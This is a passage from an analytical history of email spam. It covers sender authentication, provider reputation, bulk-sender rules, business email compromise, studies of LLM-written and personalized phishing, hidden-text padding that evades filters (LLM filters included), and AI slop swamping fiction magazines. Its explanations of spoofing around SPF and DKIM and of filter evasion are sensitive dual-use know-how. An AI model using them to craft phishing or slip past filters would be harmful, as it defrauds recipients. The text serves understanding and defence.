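Much of the money in email abuse no longer passes through a shop. A thief who gets someone's password can sell it or empty the account. In business email compromise, the sender poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to pay a false invoice by bank transfer. Other fraudsters ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency. None of them needs a merchant account to accept Visa cards. They still have to move and hide the money, but they can use a new bank account for each victim, and investigators have no short list of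 banks to work through.

Fraud also lowers the response rate a spammer needs to break even. If a false invoice brings in $50,000 and sending costs $80 per million messages, the sender would break even with one success in 625 million messages, whereas Storm's affiliate needed one sale in about 600,000. A fraudster can therefore tolerate much better filters than a pill seller can, or spend far more on each message, and LLMs have cut the cost of writing a different message for each target.

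Sending has spread out as well. Tow (2026), in *Banker's Hours*, examined 12,078 spam messages that reached his private mail server in about six weeks from mid-April 2026. He looked up 60 of the addresses they had passed through and found no home computers, only rented servers in a dozen or so countries and commercial mailing services such as Salesforce and SendGrid. This is one man's mailbox, and botnets may still send plenty of spam to others. But the messages came from 3,742 domains, about three-quarters of which sent him mail for less than a day, so the spammer would usually have finished with a domain before anyone had it shut down.

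## 2004 to 2026: sender authentication and the rise of a few large mailbox providers

Filters can judge a domain by its sending record, but a domain that sends mail for less than a day leaves almost none. A longer record is useful only if the mail really came from that domain, and SMTP lets a sender enter any address. From about 2004, engineers built checks to fix this, usually called sender authentication: the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) and, in 2012, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC).

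Phishing works better when the "From" line shows a familiar name. In the mid-2000s, researchers at Indiana University sent students phishing messages to see how many would give up their passwords. Sixteen percent did when the message seemed to come from a stranger at the university, compared with 72 percent when it seemed to come from a friend.

### One forged message and three checks

Suppose Ben pays the bills at example.net, and a fraudster wants him to believe that Ana, at example.org, has changed her bank account. The fraudster puts Ana's address on the "From" line and also gives it as the address for error reports.

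SPF checks the machine that connects to the receiving server. The people who run example.org use the Domain Name System to publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. Ben's server looks up the list, doesn't find the fraudster's machine on it, and records a failure.

The fraudster can get around this because SPF checks the address for error reports, which Ben never sees. He registers his own domain, parcel-news.example, publishes a list that includes his machine, and uses an error address at that domain. SPF now passes, and the "From" line still shows Ana.

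DKIM checks a signature on each message. Ana's server holds a secret key, and example.org publishes the matching public key. The server calculates a fingerprint of each message, including its "From" line, and signs that fingerprint with the secret key. Ben's server can then use the public key to confirm that example.org signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The fraudster doesn't have Ana's key, but DKIM lets any domain sign any message, so he signs as parcel-news.example and the signature is valid.

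DMARC checks whether SPF or DKIM passed for the domain on the "From" line, which here is example.org. Both passed for parcel-news.example instead, so the message fails. Ben's server then looks up example.org's policy for such mail, which can be "none" (deliver it as usual), "quarantine" (usually, put it in the junk folder) or "reject". Ben's server can also send example.org a report, which can show Ana's colleagues that a stranger is using their domain.

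A genuine message needs to pass only one of SPF and DKIM, because legitimate mail often fails the other. If Ben's old university address forwards his mail, SPF fails because the university's server isn't on example.org's list, but the DKIM signature remains valid. A mailing list that adds a line to the bottom of each message also breaks the signature, so both checks fail. When Yahoo set its own policy to "reject" in April 2014, postings from Yahoo members to many mailing lists bounced.

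### What a passing message proves

The fraudster can instead register exarnple.org, with "rn" in place of the "m", and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it correctly. His message will pass every check because it really does come from the domain it names. He can also steal Ana's password and write from her own account. Pill sellers can pass too, since they usually don't need to impersonate anyone and the checks don't test whether a sender is honest.

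Authentication still limits spammers. If example.org has chosen a strict policy, they can no longer exploit its reputation just by putting its name in the sender address. They have to build a reputation for a domain of their own, and whatever they do with that domain becomes part of its record.

### Why large providers filter better

Once a mailbox provider can tie a message to a domain, it can track that domain's reputation. When someone marks a message as spam, the complaint counts against the domain and the network address that sent it. Mail to addresses that don't exist also counts against the sender, because it suggests a guessed or very old list. Replies, and messages that people move out of the junk folder, count in the sender's favour. Providers don't publish exactly how much each signal counts, partly to keep an advantage over competitors and partly because spammers would use the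 information.

Sender reputation helps most with the kind of spam that Graham expected to prevail, a line of neutral text and a link. "Check out this site" means very little by itself, but it is probably fine from a domain that has sent wanted mail for ten years and probably spam from one that appeared this morning.

A large provider can build up such a score much faster. Suppose there are four billion mailboxes in the world, and a spammer uses a new domain to send a million messages to them at random. A provider with one billion mailboxes gets about 250,000 copies. If one recipient in 500 presses the spam button and the provider blocks the domain after 50 complaints, it will have delivered 25,000 copies and can stop the other 225,000. A company that runs its own server for 1,000 people would receive a quarter of a message on average, so it will probably never see the domain, and if it does,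 it will have no earlier complaints to judge it by.

Complaints also show whether people wanted a mailing, which the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse's counts could not. A newsletter and a pill advertisement may both go to a million people, but far fewer people will complain about the newsletter.

This is very different from Graham's plan for a filter trained by each user. Large providers do give some weight to what each person opens and deletes, but their filters work well mostly because they pool everyone's reactions. The drawback is that other people's dislikes can affect what mail a reader gets.

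### Rules for bulk senders

By 2024 the biggest providers were powerful enough to set conditions for everyone else who sent email. Since 1 February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have applied to anyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts, with stricter requirements for those who send more than 5,000 messages a day.

| Requirement | All senders | More than 5,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
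| SPF and DKIM | At least one | Both |
| DMARC | Optional | Required, though the policy may be "none" |
| "From" domain matches the SPF or DKIM domain | Optional | Required |
| One-click unsubscribing from marketing mail | Optional | Required |
| Messages that users report as spam | Below 0.3 percent | Below 0.3 percent |

Every sender must also use an encrypted connection and a machine whose name and network address match in the Domain Name System. Yahoo brought in similar rules in 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. According to *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*, a guide for marketers by Satish M (2026), the rules have hardly changed since then, but the penalties for breaking them have. Gmail has been enforcing its rules more strictly since November 2025, with temporary and permanent refusals of mail that breaks them.

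The unsubscribe rule goes further than CAN-SPAM did. In 2003 people were afraid to click "remove me" in case it confirmed that somebody read the address. Now they can unsubscribe with a button in the mail program, without visiting a page the sender controls. Enforcement is also much easier than in court, where the FTC brought only 20 cases in two years. Google only has to refuse the message, wherever the sender is.

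The authentication rules are weaker than they look, though. Google lets a bulk sender set its DMARC policy to "none", which means the sender asks receivers to take no action against forgeries of its domain. Spammers can also comply with the technical rules on a domain that costs a dollar, but they will find it much harder to keep complaints below three in a thousand.

### How well email works now

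The best available estimate is 160 billion spam messages a day, nearly half of all email. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives no source for it, so it is only a rough guide. Laurie and Clayton's figures for mid-2004 work out at about 47 billion spam messages a day and 25 billion wanted ones. If both estimates are about right, spam has more than tripled since then, but its share of email has fallen because other mail has grown about sevenfold.

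When Google announced its bulk-sender rules in October 2023, it said Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day and stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives a figure of only hundreds of millions a day, which is probably much too low.

If 15 billion is 99.9 percent of the total, about 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through, or roughly one for every hundred accounts. Many Gmail users would say they see more than that. Google can count a missed message as spam only if it later finds out, usually because somebody reports it, and most people delete the message without reporting it. The 99.9 percent also leaves out false positives, the legitimate messages sent to the junk folder. Google can't easily count those because people who never look in the folder won't move them out.

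Fraud looks much worse. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) ranks business email compromise as the second most expensive crime reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, after investment fraud. Business email compromise made up about 15 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Business email compromise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
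| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

Losses in 2025 were 10 percent higher than in 2024 but only 3 percent higher than in 2023, so the problem is large and persistent more than fast-growing. Some victims never report their losses, so the true total is probably higher.

The 2025 losses are about fifteen times Rao and Reiley's estimate of what spam advertising earned worldwide in a year, and they include only losses reported to one American agency. Ordinary phishing and spoofing led to nearly eight times as many complaints in 2025 but only $216 million in losses, about $1,100 per complaint.

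Filters that look for bulk mail miss forged invoices. If the fraudster writes from a stolen account, sender authentication doesn't stop him either, and the account's good reputation helps his message get through. Banks may be better placed to stop this kind of fraud.

The FBI describes a March 2025 case in which a buyer of retirement age in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase. An email that seemed to come from the title company led the buyer to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. After a complaint, the bureau's recovery team got the bank to freeze the account. Its owner was another victim, whom fraudsters had instructed to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a similar email led a city office in Oregon to send more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank raised the alarm and the Oregon bank recalled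 the payment.

Fraudsters can use a new bank account for each victim, but they don't always do so. In 2025 the recovery team dealt with 3,900 attempted thefts of various kinds, worth $1.16 billion, and froze 58 percent of the money. The team can only help people who notice and report the theft quickly.

### Honest mail that doesn't arrive

Sender reputation works badly for people who send little email. If a village choir emails its concert dates to 200 Gmail users and one of them presses the spam button, perhaps by mistake, the complaint rate is 0.5 percent, which is over Google's limit. A shop that sends a million messages can get almost 3,000 complaints and stay under the limit.

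New senders have a similar problem. Nearly all mail from previously unseen addresses is junk, so filters are right to suspect it, even when it comes from an honest person who has just set up a mail server. That person may also have rented a network address that a spammer previously used. A large mailing company can spread this risk over thousands of customers, which is one reason to pay such a company instead of running a server.

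Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, found that smaller and independent senders face "significant and often opaque barriers" to delivery. They note that the big providers' filters don't give senders reasons for their decisions. They don't estimate how much legitimate mail goes missing, which would be very hard to measure because neither the sender nor the recipient can usually tell when a message is lost.

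Google gives senders some feedback. It refuses some unauthenticated mail with a specific error code, and its Postmaster Tools site shows senders their complaint rates. But the site shows little or nothing to domains that send small amounts of mail, and it doesn't explain why Google filtered a particular message. A message in the junk folder counts as delivered, so the sender gets no bounce or other notice.

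### The argument over political mail

Republicans in the United States have complained the most about this. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, accusing it of holding back the party's email because of the party's political views. Google denied it, and a court later dismissed the case. The Federal Election Commission also dismissed a complaint that Google had in effect helped the Democrats by filtering out more Republican than Democratic fundraising email.

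The argument came back in August 2025, after the New York Post reported that Gmail was marking messages with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, wrote to the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that Gmail blocked Republican messages and let similar Democratic ones through. He suggested that this could break the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Google replied that its filters "apply equally", according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

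People who track spam worldwide told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's mail was getting blocked more because its sending methods were increasingly spammier than those of ActBlue, the Democratic platform.

A difference in blocking rates can't settle whether Google's filter is biased, because a neutral filter will also block more mail from a party that mails more people who never signed up. To show bias, someone would have to compare Republican and Democratic mailings that drew the same share of complaints, and only Google has that data. The spam trackers' explanation seems more likely, but people who distrust Google have no way to check it.

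Google responded by exempting campaigns from the usual filtering. It ran a pilot programme that ended in early 2023 and started a permanent version on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, any candidate, party or political committee registered with an election authority can join. Campaign Verify, a nonprofit, checks each participant's identity and background. Participants may use only one verified address per domain and must keep their complaint rate below 0.3 percent over 14 days. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, adds that Google can suspend campaigns that break the rules, and their mail then goes through the normal filters again. Gmail users can still block a campaign or report its messages.

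This kind of verification goes well beyond DMARC, because it ties a domain to a real organisation that someone can hold to account. But it favours politicians over the choir, which must meet the same complaint limit and also get past the filter. A campaign that mails people who never asked for it could easily stay under the limit, since few people report the mail they delete. CAN-SPAM doesn't prohibit this either, because it covers only commercial mail.

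Republican consultants welcomed the programme. One, Mike Hahn, said that technology companies had censored his party for most of a decade. Another, Eric Wilson, credited the Democrats' lead in fundraising to their "email marketing infrastructure", which seems closer to the spam trackers' explanation than to Hahn's.

### Better inboxes, fewer ways to object

Gamba and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the history of spam filtering with those of ad blockers, video and product recommendation systems, and automated investment advice. They asked whether users of each technology could organise to challenge how it treated them. In the case of spam, they found that inboxes improved substantially while users' ability to organise and contest filtering collapsed.

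Their explanation starts with the early blocklists. Anyone who ran a mail server could see which addresses were sending spam, argue in public about what belonged on a list, and subscribe to a different list or start one. Later, the most useful evidence came from how millions of recipients react to a sender, and only the large providers have that data. Volunteers who think Gmail is too harsh on small senders can't examine its data or build a rival filter that would matter to Gmail's users. European privacy law also limits how far services can share reputation data, which makes it harder for small operators to pool what they know.

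The large mailbox providers and other companies discuss their methods at an industry forum, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group. It restricts membership and doesn't publish its proceedings, so most senders subject to its standards have no part in setting them.

The paper leaves open whether the better inboxes required the loss of organised challenge, calling this "a causal question the cases do not settle". As a sign that central control isn't always necessary, it cites uBlock Origin, an ad blocker that relies on lists kept by volunteers. In Firefox, uBlock Origin blocks far more advertising than the filter Google builds into Chrome.

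Ad blocking is easier, however. Advertising companies use the same publicly visible servers for months or years, while a spammer may drop a domain within hours. Spam filters need many fresh reports, which favours large providers. But the reports don't have to belong to one company. Vipul's Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse pooled them from many servers, and Spamhaus still publishes lists that anyone's server can use.

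Mailbox providers have a good reason to keep their filters' weights secret. Lowd and Meek showed how much a spammer gains from seeing which test messages get through, so a provider that explained every decision in detail would be helping spammers. But this doesn't explain why a choir that has done nothing wrong can't get a person to review its case.

The blocklist era was also less open than the comparison may suggest. ORBS listed servers without notice, and some operators blocked innocent customers on purpose. Gamba and colleagues mention complaints that lists shut out whole regions. The people who could argue back were mostly other server administrators, and ordinary users had little say then either. Since then, a few thousand technically skilled people have lost the ability to object on everyone's behalf and do something about it.

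### What happened to the telephone

Telephone companies have tried something similar to DKIM. Callers had long been able to make any number appear on the recipient's screen, and fraudsters often chose a local one. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs each call and the recipient's company checks the signature. Engineers published the standards in 2017 and 2018, and some phone companies were using them by 2019. At the end of that year the US Congress passed a law that told regulators to make the system compulsory, and regulators gave large phone companies until 30 June 2021 to comply.

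The signature also carries a grade. An "A" means the company knows the customer and knows that he has the right to use the number. A "B" means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a "C" means only that it knows where the call entered its network. Some older parts of the telephone network can't carry the signature, so it gets lost. As with email, a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get an "A".

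By then most Americans had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers. In July 2020 Pew Research Center found that only 19 percent generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called, while 67 percent didn't answer but would check for a voicemail, and 14 percent ignored the voicemail too. Authentication came too late to prevent this, and a tick beside a stranger's number gives people little reason to start answering, since they still don't know what the stranger wants.

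Email was easier to protect than the telephone. A filter can scan an email before the recipient sees it, and the email can sit in a folder for a week without bothering anyone. A phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before anyone has spoken, and the ringing interrupts the recipient immediately. So the telephone became less useful for reaching strangers, although it works as well as ever between people who know each other. People who let unknown callers go to voicemail can judge the message before they reply, much as they can with email.

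## 2022 to 2026: AI-written spam reaches the inbox

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought LLMs to the general public. Spammers could now generate fluent text in most languages for almost nothing, with a different version for every recipient. This threatened learning filters, fingerprinting and readers' ability to spot bad English, which all depend on a message's wording. Sender authentication and sender reputation don't depend on the text.

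### How much spam AI writes

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a particular email. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often AI-text detectors were wrong. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks, had hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, some of them from before ChatGPT. Attackers almost certainly wrote those older emails without an LLM, so the researchers counted any that a detector labelled as AI-written as a false alarm. They also generated their own emails with LLMs to see how well the detectors recognised them.

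All three detectors the researchers tried showed a steady rise in LLM-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, they estimated that LLMs wrote at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the business email compromise messages in their data for April 2025.

Attackers mostly used LLMs to polish their emails and produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written emails as more formal, with fewer grammatical errors, and compares the reworded versions to marketers' tests of which wording sells best. Most recipients lived where English is widely spoken. Spammers may have gained more in other languages, where their own writing was probably worse.

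The 51 percent figure measures how much of the spam was written by AI, not how much harm it did. If a spammer gets an LLM to correct the grammar in an old pill advertisement, the AI-written share goes up, but people don't necessarily receive more spam or lose more money. The figure also comes from mail that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show whether AI-written mail gets past filters more often. The AI share was much lower in business email compromise, which costs victims far more. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, did not find the 51 percent worrying as long as the spam remained text.

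A newer measurement gives very different results. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report*, from a company that trains employees to report phishing, put the AI-generated share of reported threats at 1 to 4 percent for most of 2025, then 56 percent in December and 40 percent in January 2026. Hoxhunt looked for signs such as descriptive comments in an email's code, according to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026). Hao and colleagues had looked at the prose, and mostly at a different kind of mail. AI-generated emails would be harder for Hoxhunt to identify if fraudsters deleted the comments. The December jump probably owes more to a few large campaigns than to thousands of criminals changing their habits at once.

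### Cheap spam and targeted spam

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who has moderated online communities since about 2004, argued on his blog aphyr in 2025 that spam used to have two stable forms. One was cheap to produce and easy to catch, like the identical Viagra advertisements in his junk folder, and presumably made money through volume. The other was spear phishing, or fraud aimed at a particular person, which required the fraudster to choose a target, find out who the target's colleagues were and write a plausible message. These messages were more likely to get through filters, but took so much work that they were generally profitable only against valuable targets.

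Kingsbury thinks LLMs make a specific message almost as cheap to write as a generic one. His main evidence was the comments on his blog. One began with a remark about walking past vibrant flowers, then recommended an online game, with a link. He estimated that before 2023, a spammer would have paid somebody a few cents to write that. Moderators also take longer to check each comment when it might be from a sincere but awkward reader.

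This is one moderator's experience, and he only suspected that LLMs had written the comments. But his argument depends on LLMs being able to write personal messages that work better than generic ones, and to do it cheaply enough to target ordinary people, and researchers can test both.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalized phishing emails written by LLMs on a university's staff, as part of its phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Their program searched the web for each staff member's email address and read the first five results. It found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 staff. LLMs then wrote a short profile of each person and an email tailored to it. For comparison, a phishing researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

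| Email | People | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by an expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by LLMs | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 3.7% |

Fluent AI text had no advantage by itself, since the two generic emails did about equally well. Personal details helped, but probably less than the table suggests. Everyone who received a personal email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, and about 6 percent clicked. Personal details therefore seem to have somewhat less than doubled the click rate, although this comparison depends on only about 30 clicks.

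People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3 percent of the time, compared with more than 12 percent for people with short or medium ones. When the LLMs had more information, they tended to paraphrase it and lose the details that made a message personal.

The university exempted these emails from its spam filter, so the experiment tested only readers. The staff had also received a warning about phishing a week earlier, which probably lowered the click rates. Someone who clicks a link won't necessarily type in a password.

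Other experiments produced much higher rates. Czybik and colleagues describe a study of 112 people in which up to 44 percent clicked on AI-written emails and up to 79 percent on emails by people who used psychological techniques. Frank on Fraud's *Artificial Intelligence Achieves 54% Success Rate in Email Scams* (2025) reports a Harvard study of 101 people in which 54 percent clicked on AI-written emails, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In a larger test of 36,699 people in organisations of various sizes, rates exceeded 30 percent, particularly at smaller companies. Bethany and colleagues, in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), studied about 9,000 people at a large organisation and found that AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside it could match those written by people.

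These rates vary so much with the pretext and the recipient that we can't use them to say how many people would fall for an AI-written email. But LLMs clearly write phishing emails at least about as well as ordinary criminals do, though skilled people sometimes write much better ones.

### What a personal email costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 emails with LLMs, or 3 cents each. If an expert's time cost $20 an hour, each email the expert wrote would cost about $2.30. Given the click rates, each click would cost about 30 cents with LLMs and almost $10 with the expert. The expert's emails were clicked more than twice as often, but a fraudster would get about thirty times as many clicks for the same money by using LLMs.

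Three cents an email is still about 375 times the $80 per million that spammers once charged for bulk mail. By the profit formula, an affiliate who earned $49 per pharmacy order would need one sale for every 1,600 personalized emails to break even, but Storm made one for every 12.4 million messages. Someone who steals $123,000, the average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025, could break even with one success in about 4 million emails. So Kingsbury's gap is closing for fraud but is still wide for selling pills. Advertisers can use LLMs more cheaply by having them reword one sales pitch many times, without researching the recipients.

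Fraudsters can also send personalised emails at scale without an LLM. On 1 June 2026, one fraudster contacted more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft. In some emails, the sender posed as a chief executive who wanted his salary paid into a new account. A script filled in the names and sent the emails to addresses such as "payroll", and the emails passed SPF and DKIM checks. Microsoft attributed the campaign's scale to automation and didn't mention an LLM.

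Most such frauds begin with little text. In the second quarter of 2026, between 87 and 92 percent of the opening messages that Microsoft classed as business email compromise were generic, like "Are you at your desk?" An LLM can hardly improve on these messages. It could save a fraudster much more work after someone replies, by carrying on dozens of conversations at once.

### One server's flood

Until the middle of April 2026, Rob Tow's private mail server in New Mexico received a median of 7 spam messages a day. Within a week the number rose about fortyfold, to around 290 on weekdays, and it was still at that level at the end of May. The messages had 6,308 different subject lines and came from thousands of throwaway domains.

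Tow found that 5,824 of the emails, nearly half, contained hidden text. The typical hidden passage was 177 words long and unrelated to the email's sales pitch. Most read like friendly notes, such as an apology for a late reply. This is Bayesian poisoning again, but the padding used in 2004 was often a jumble of words, while Tow's tests classed 98 percent of these passages as coherent English. He checked the result by reading 361 of the messages.

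Some spammers accidentally left their instructions to the LLM in the messages. They had told it to keep the same brand and offer but change the wording and layout every time. They had also told it to add something to each copy to make it unique, which would defeat fingerprinting systems like Vipul's Razor.

People still seem to have been running the campaigns. Spam fell by more than half at weekends and peaked in the early afternoon on the American east coast. Tow concluded that the spammers themselves kept office hours. He had first suspected infected office computers, which people switch off at night, but none of the sending machines he looked up was an office computer.

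All of this comes from one mailbox. Tow thinks a campaign added his address to its targets, and he traced the flood to a few dozen operations at most. The messages also came from his spam folder, so his filters had caught most of them. They show that spammers are using AI-written padding on a large scale, but not that it works.

OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. That number is small compared with the billions of phishing messages that Microsoft detects every quarter.

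### Has the total gone up?

If cheap AI text had caused a widespread increase in spam, it should appear in the large-scale counts of phishing. Microsoft counts the phishing emails it detects. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the fake websites that phishing emails lead to. *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) gives APWG's latest figures.

| 2026 | Phishing emails, Microsoft | Phishing websites, APWG |
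|---|---|---|
| January to March | 8.3 billion | 971,181 |
| April to June | 7.6 billion | 1,069,681 |
| July to September | 7.3 billion | – |

Microsoft (2026) says in its annual security report that it screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day, so phishing made up less than 2 percent of them. Microsoft's quarterly phishing totals fell through the months when Tow's server was flooded. APWG (2026) reported in February that its annual count of phishing attacks barely rose, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. By then LLMs were already writing a large share of malicious mail. Until then, AI seems mostly to have replaced text that people would have written anyway.

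The most recent months look worse. APWG counted 425,808 phishing sites in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which draws on several feeds, shows that phishing reports rose 43 percent between the three months to April and the three months to July. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that Microsoft detected nearly 3 billion phishing emails in September, 41 percent more than in August but only slightly more than the 2.9 billion in January.

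These increases could be the start of a much larger rise, but a few months are not enough to tell, and none of the counts shows how much of the increase AI caused. The measurements also disagree. The security company Cofense reported that phishing had doubled in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*. Cofense sells protection from phishing, so it has a reason to emphasise growth, but the figures may also differ because each company sees different customers' mail. APWG's figures depend on people reporting phishing, and it says that some mail systems now stop users from forwarding suspicious emails to it.

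Pressure on the criminals' suppliers still works at least sometimes. In March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and other partners disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing pages. Emails linked to it fell from 8.9 million in February to about 21,000 in July, according to Microsoft. Spam recovered within months of the McColo shutdown, but by the end of June no single service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale. However, Tycoon2FA accounted for only a few million of the billions of phishing emails each month, so its loss can't explain much of the fall in Microsoft's total.

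### Filters that read for the purpose

An LLM can also help defenders by judging what the sender asks for as well as how the message is worded. Fraudsters can easily reword a message but still have to ask for the money, so an LLM can recognise that a sender claims to be the boss and wants a salary paid into a new account, however he phrases it.

Tow now filters his mail this way, with a model on his own machine. He found that one operation switched from health insurance to life insurance to debt relief in a single afternoon, changing its domains and artwork but keeping a recognisable pitch structure. He says the method "mostly works" and gives no error rates.

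*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) summarises published detection results. One LLM-based system, trained on older phishing and ordinary mail, had an F1 score of 91 percent on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. F1 combines the share of phishing that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both were 91 percent, about one alarm in eleven would be a false positive. Bethany and colleagues built a detector that identified 98.96 percent of AI-written phishing emails.

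Neither figure shows how much wanted mail these filters would lose in everyday use. Paul Graham's filter misfiled about 0.06 percent of his wanted mail, and 333 phishing emails can't show whether an LLM would do better or worse. Hidden padding can also fool an LLM filter that reads the whole message, so the filter needs to look at what the recipient will see. Long passages of hidden, unrelated text are also a useful warning sign.

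Computing cost is the other difficulty. The system that scored 91 percent relied on models with more than 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an LLM. Suppose an LLM could read an email for a hundredth of a cent. Tow would pay about 3 cents a day to check his spam, but Microsoft would pay $520,000 a day to check all its mail. A mailbox provider would have to pay for far more LLM use than a fraudster, who pays only for the messages he writes.

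Providers can cut costs by using an LLM only when cheaper checks are inconclusive. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large model's judgments, as *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* proposes. Large-scale analysis is already practical for research. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to analyse 2.9 million phishing emails from the 13 months to June 2026, about as many emails as Microsoft screens in less than a minute.

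Older defences still stop much of the spam. Cloudflare's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* argues that filters which examine every part of an email are not "deceived by nicely-worded emails". Cloudflare sells such filters, but the argument is sound as far as it goes, since better prose does not improve a domain's bad reputation. Some of the worst failures have little to do with AI. Between July and September 2026 Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages that forged the domains of business services such as DocuSign. Many reached people despite failing authentication and being identified as malicious by Microsoft, because users or their organisations had set up exceptions that overrode the filter.

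### Google sues over Gemini

In June 2026 Google filed its first lawsuit over misuse of Gemini, its LLM. The defendants, a China-based group known as the Outsider Enterprise, sold phishing tools for as little as $88 a week (Swift, 2026, *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*). Google accused the group of racketeering and trademark violations.

The scams in this case were text messages, some of which posed as Google or warned about a parcel. According to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), Google alleged that the group sent 2.5 million such texts to Android users in two weeks in May. The scammers encouraged one another to use Gemini to write the code for their fake websites.

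It isn't clear how much Gemini added, because the group also offered nearly 300 ready-made templates. 9to5Google noticed that Google's blog post about the lawsuit never explicitly mentions the scammers' use of Gemini. Google also used AI to detect scams. According to an article quoted in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (Schneier, 2026), the scam detection in Google's messaging app apparently stops 10 billion scam texts a month, so it probably caught some of the group's messages.

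The lawsuit faces the same problem as many American spam cases twenty years earlier, since a judgment in New York is hard to enforce against people in China. Google can also close the scammers' Gemini accounts, which may be quicker. But neither step would affect a criminal who runs freely available models on his own hardware, as Czybik and colleagues did, because no AI company can see his prompts or cut him off.

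## 2023 to 2026: AI slop in places without a spam filter

Email had more than twenty years of spam defences when LLMs arrived. Magazines that took story submissions from strangers and software projects that took bug reports from anyone usually had few defences, because they had hardly needed them. A bad short story used to take days to write and a few minutes to reject, which kept the number of bad stories manageable. An LLM can write one in seconds, but an editor still needs a few minutes to reject it.

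### How "slop" got its name

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a popular blog about LLMs, helped to spread the word "slop". Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, quoted a Twitter post predicting that it would enter the dictionary for unwanted AI material as "spam" had for unwanted email. He was happy to use LLMs for many purposes himself and insisted that "not all AI-generated content is slop". He objected to people sharing AI output they hadn't checked with others who hadn't asked for it. One of his examples was a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights visitors shouldn't miss.

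Willison told the Guardian that before the word "spam" came into general use, it wasn't clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour. He hoped the word "slop" would help people see that publishing unreviewed AI text is bad behaviour too.

Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content produced with AI, usually in quantity. That definition leaves out Willison's main point, whether anybody checked the content. It also ties the word to AI, whereas people can use the word "spam" without blaming a particular technology, because spam can arrive by email, text message or telephone.

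### Fiction magazines

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, paid 12 cents a word and accepted stories all year round. Before October 2022 its editor, Neil Clarke, banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written stories, according to Fast Company Middle East (2023). He banned 50 in December, just after ChatGPT came out, and almost 120 in January. By the middle of February, 38 percent of the month's submissions had led to bans, according to figures quoted by Willison (2023). Clarke noticed that the problem was worst at magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions, and he blamed websites that promote writing as a way to make money.

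On 20 February he stopped accepting stories. By then he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

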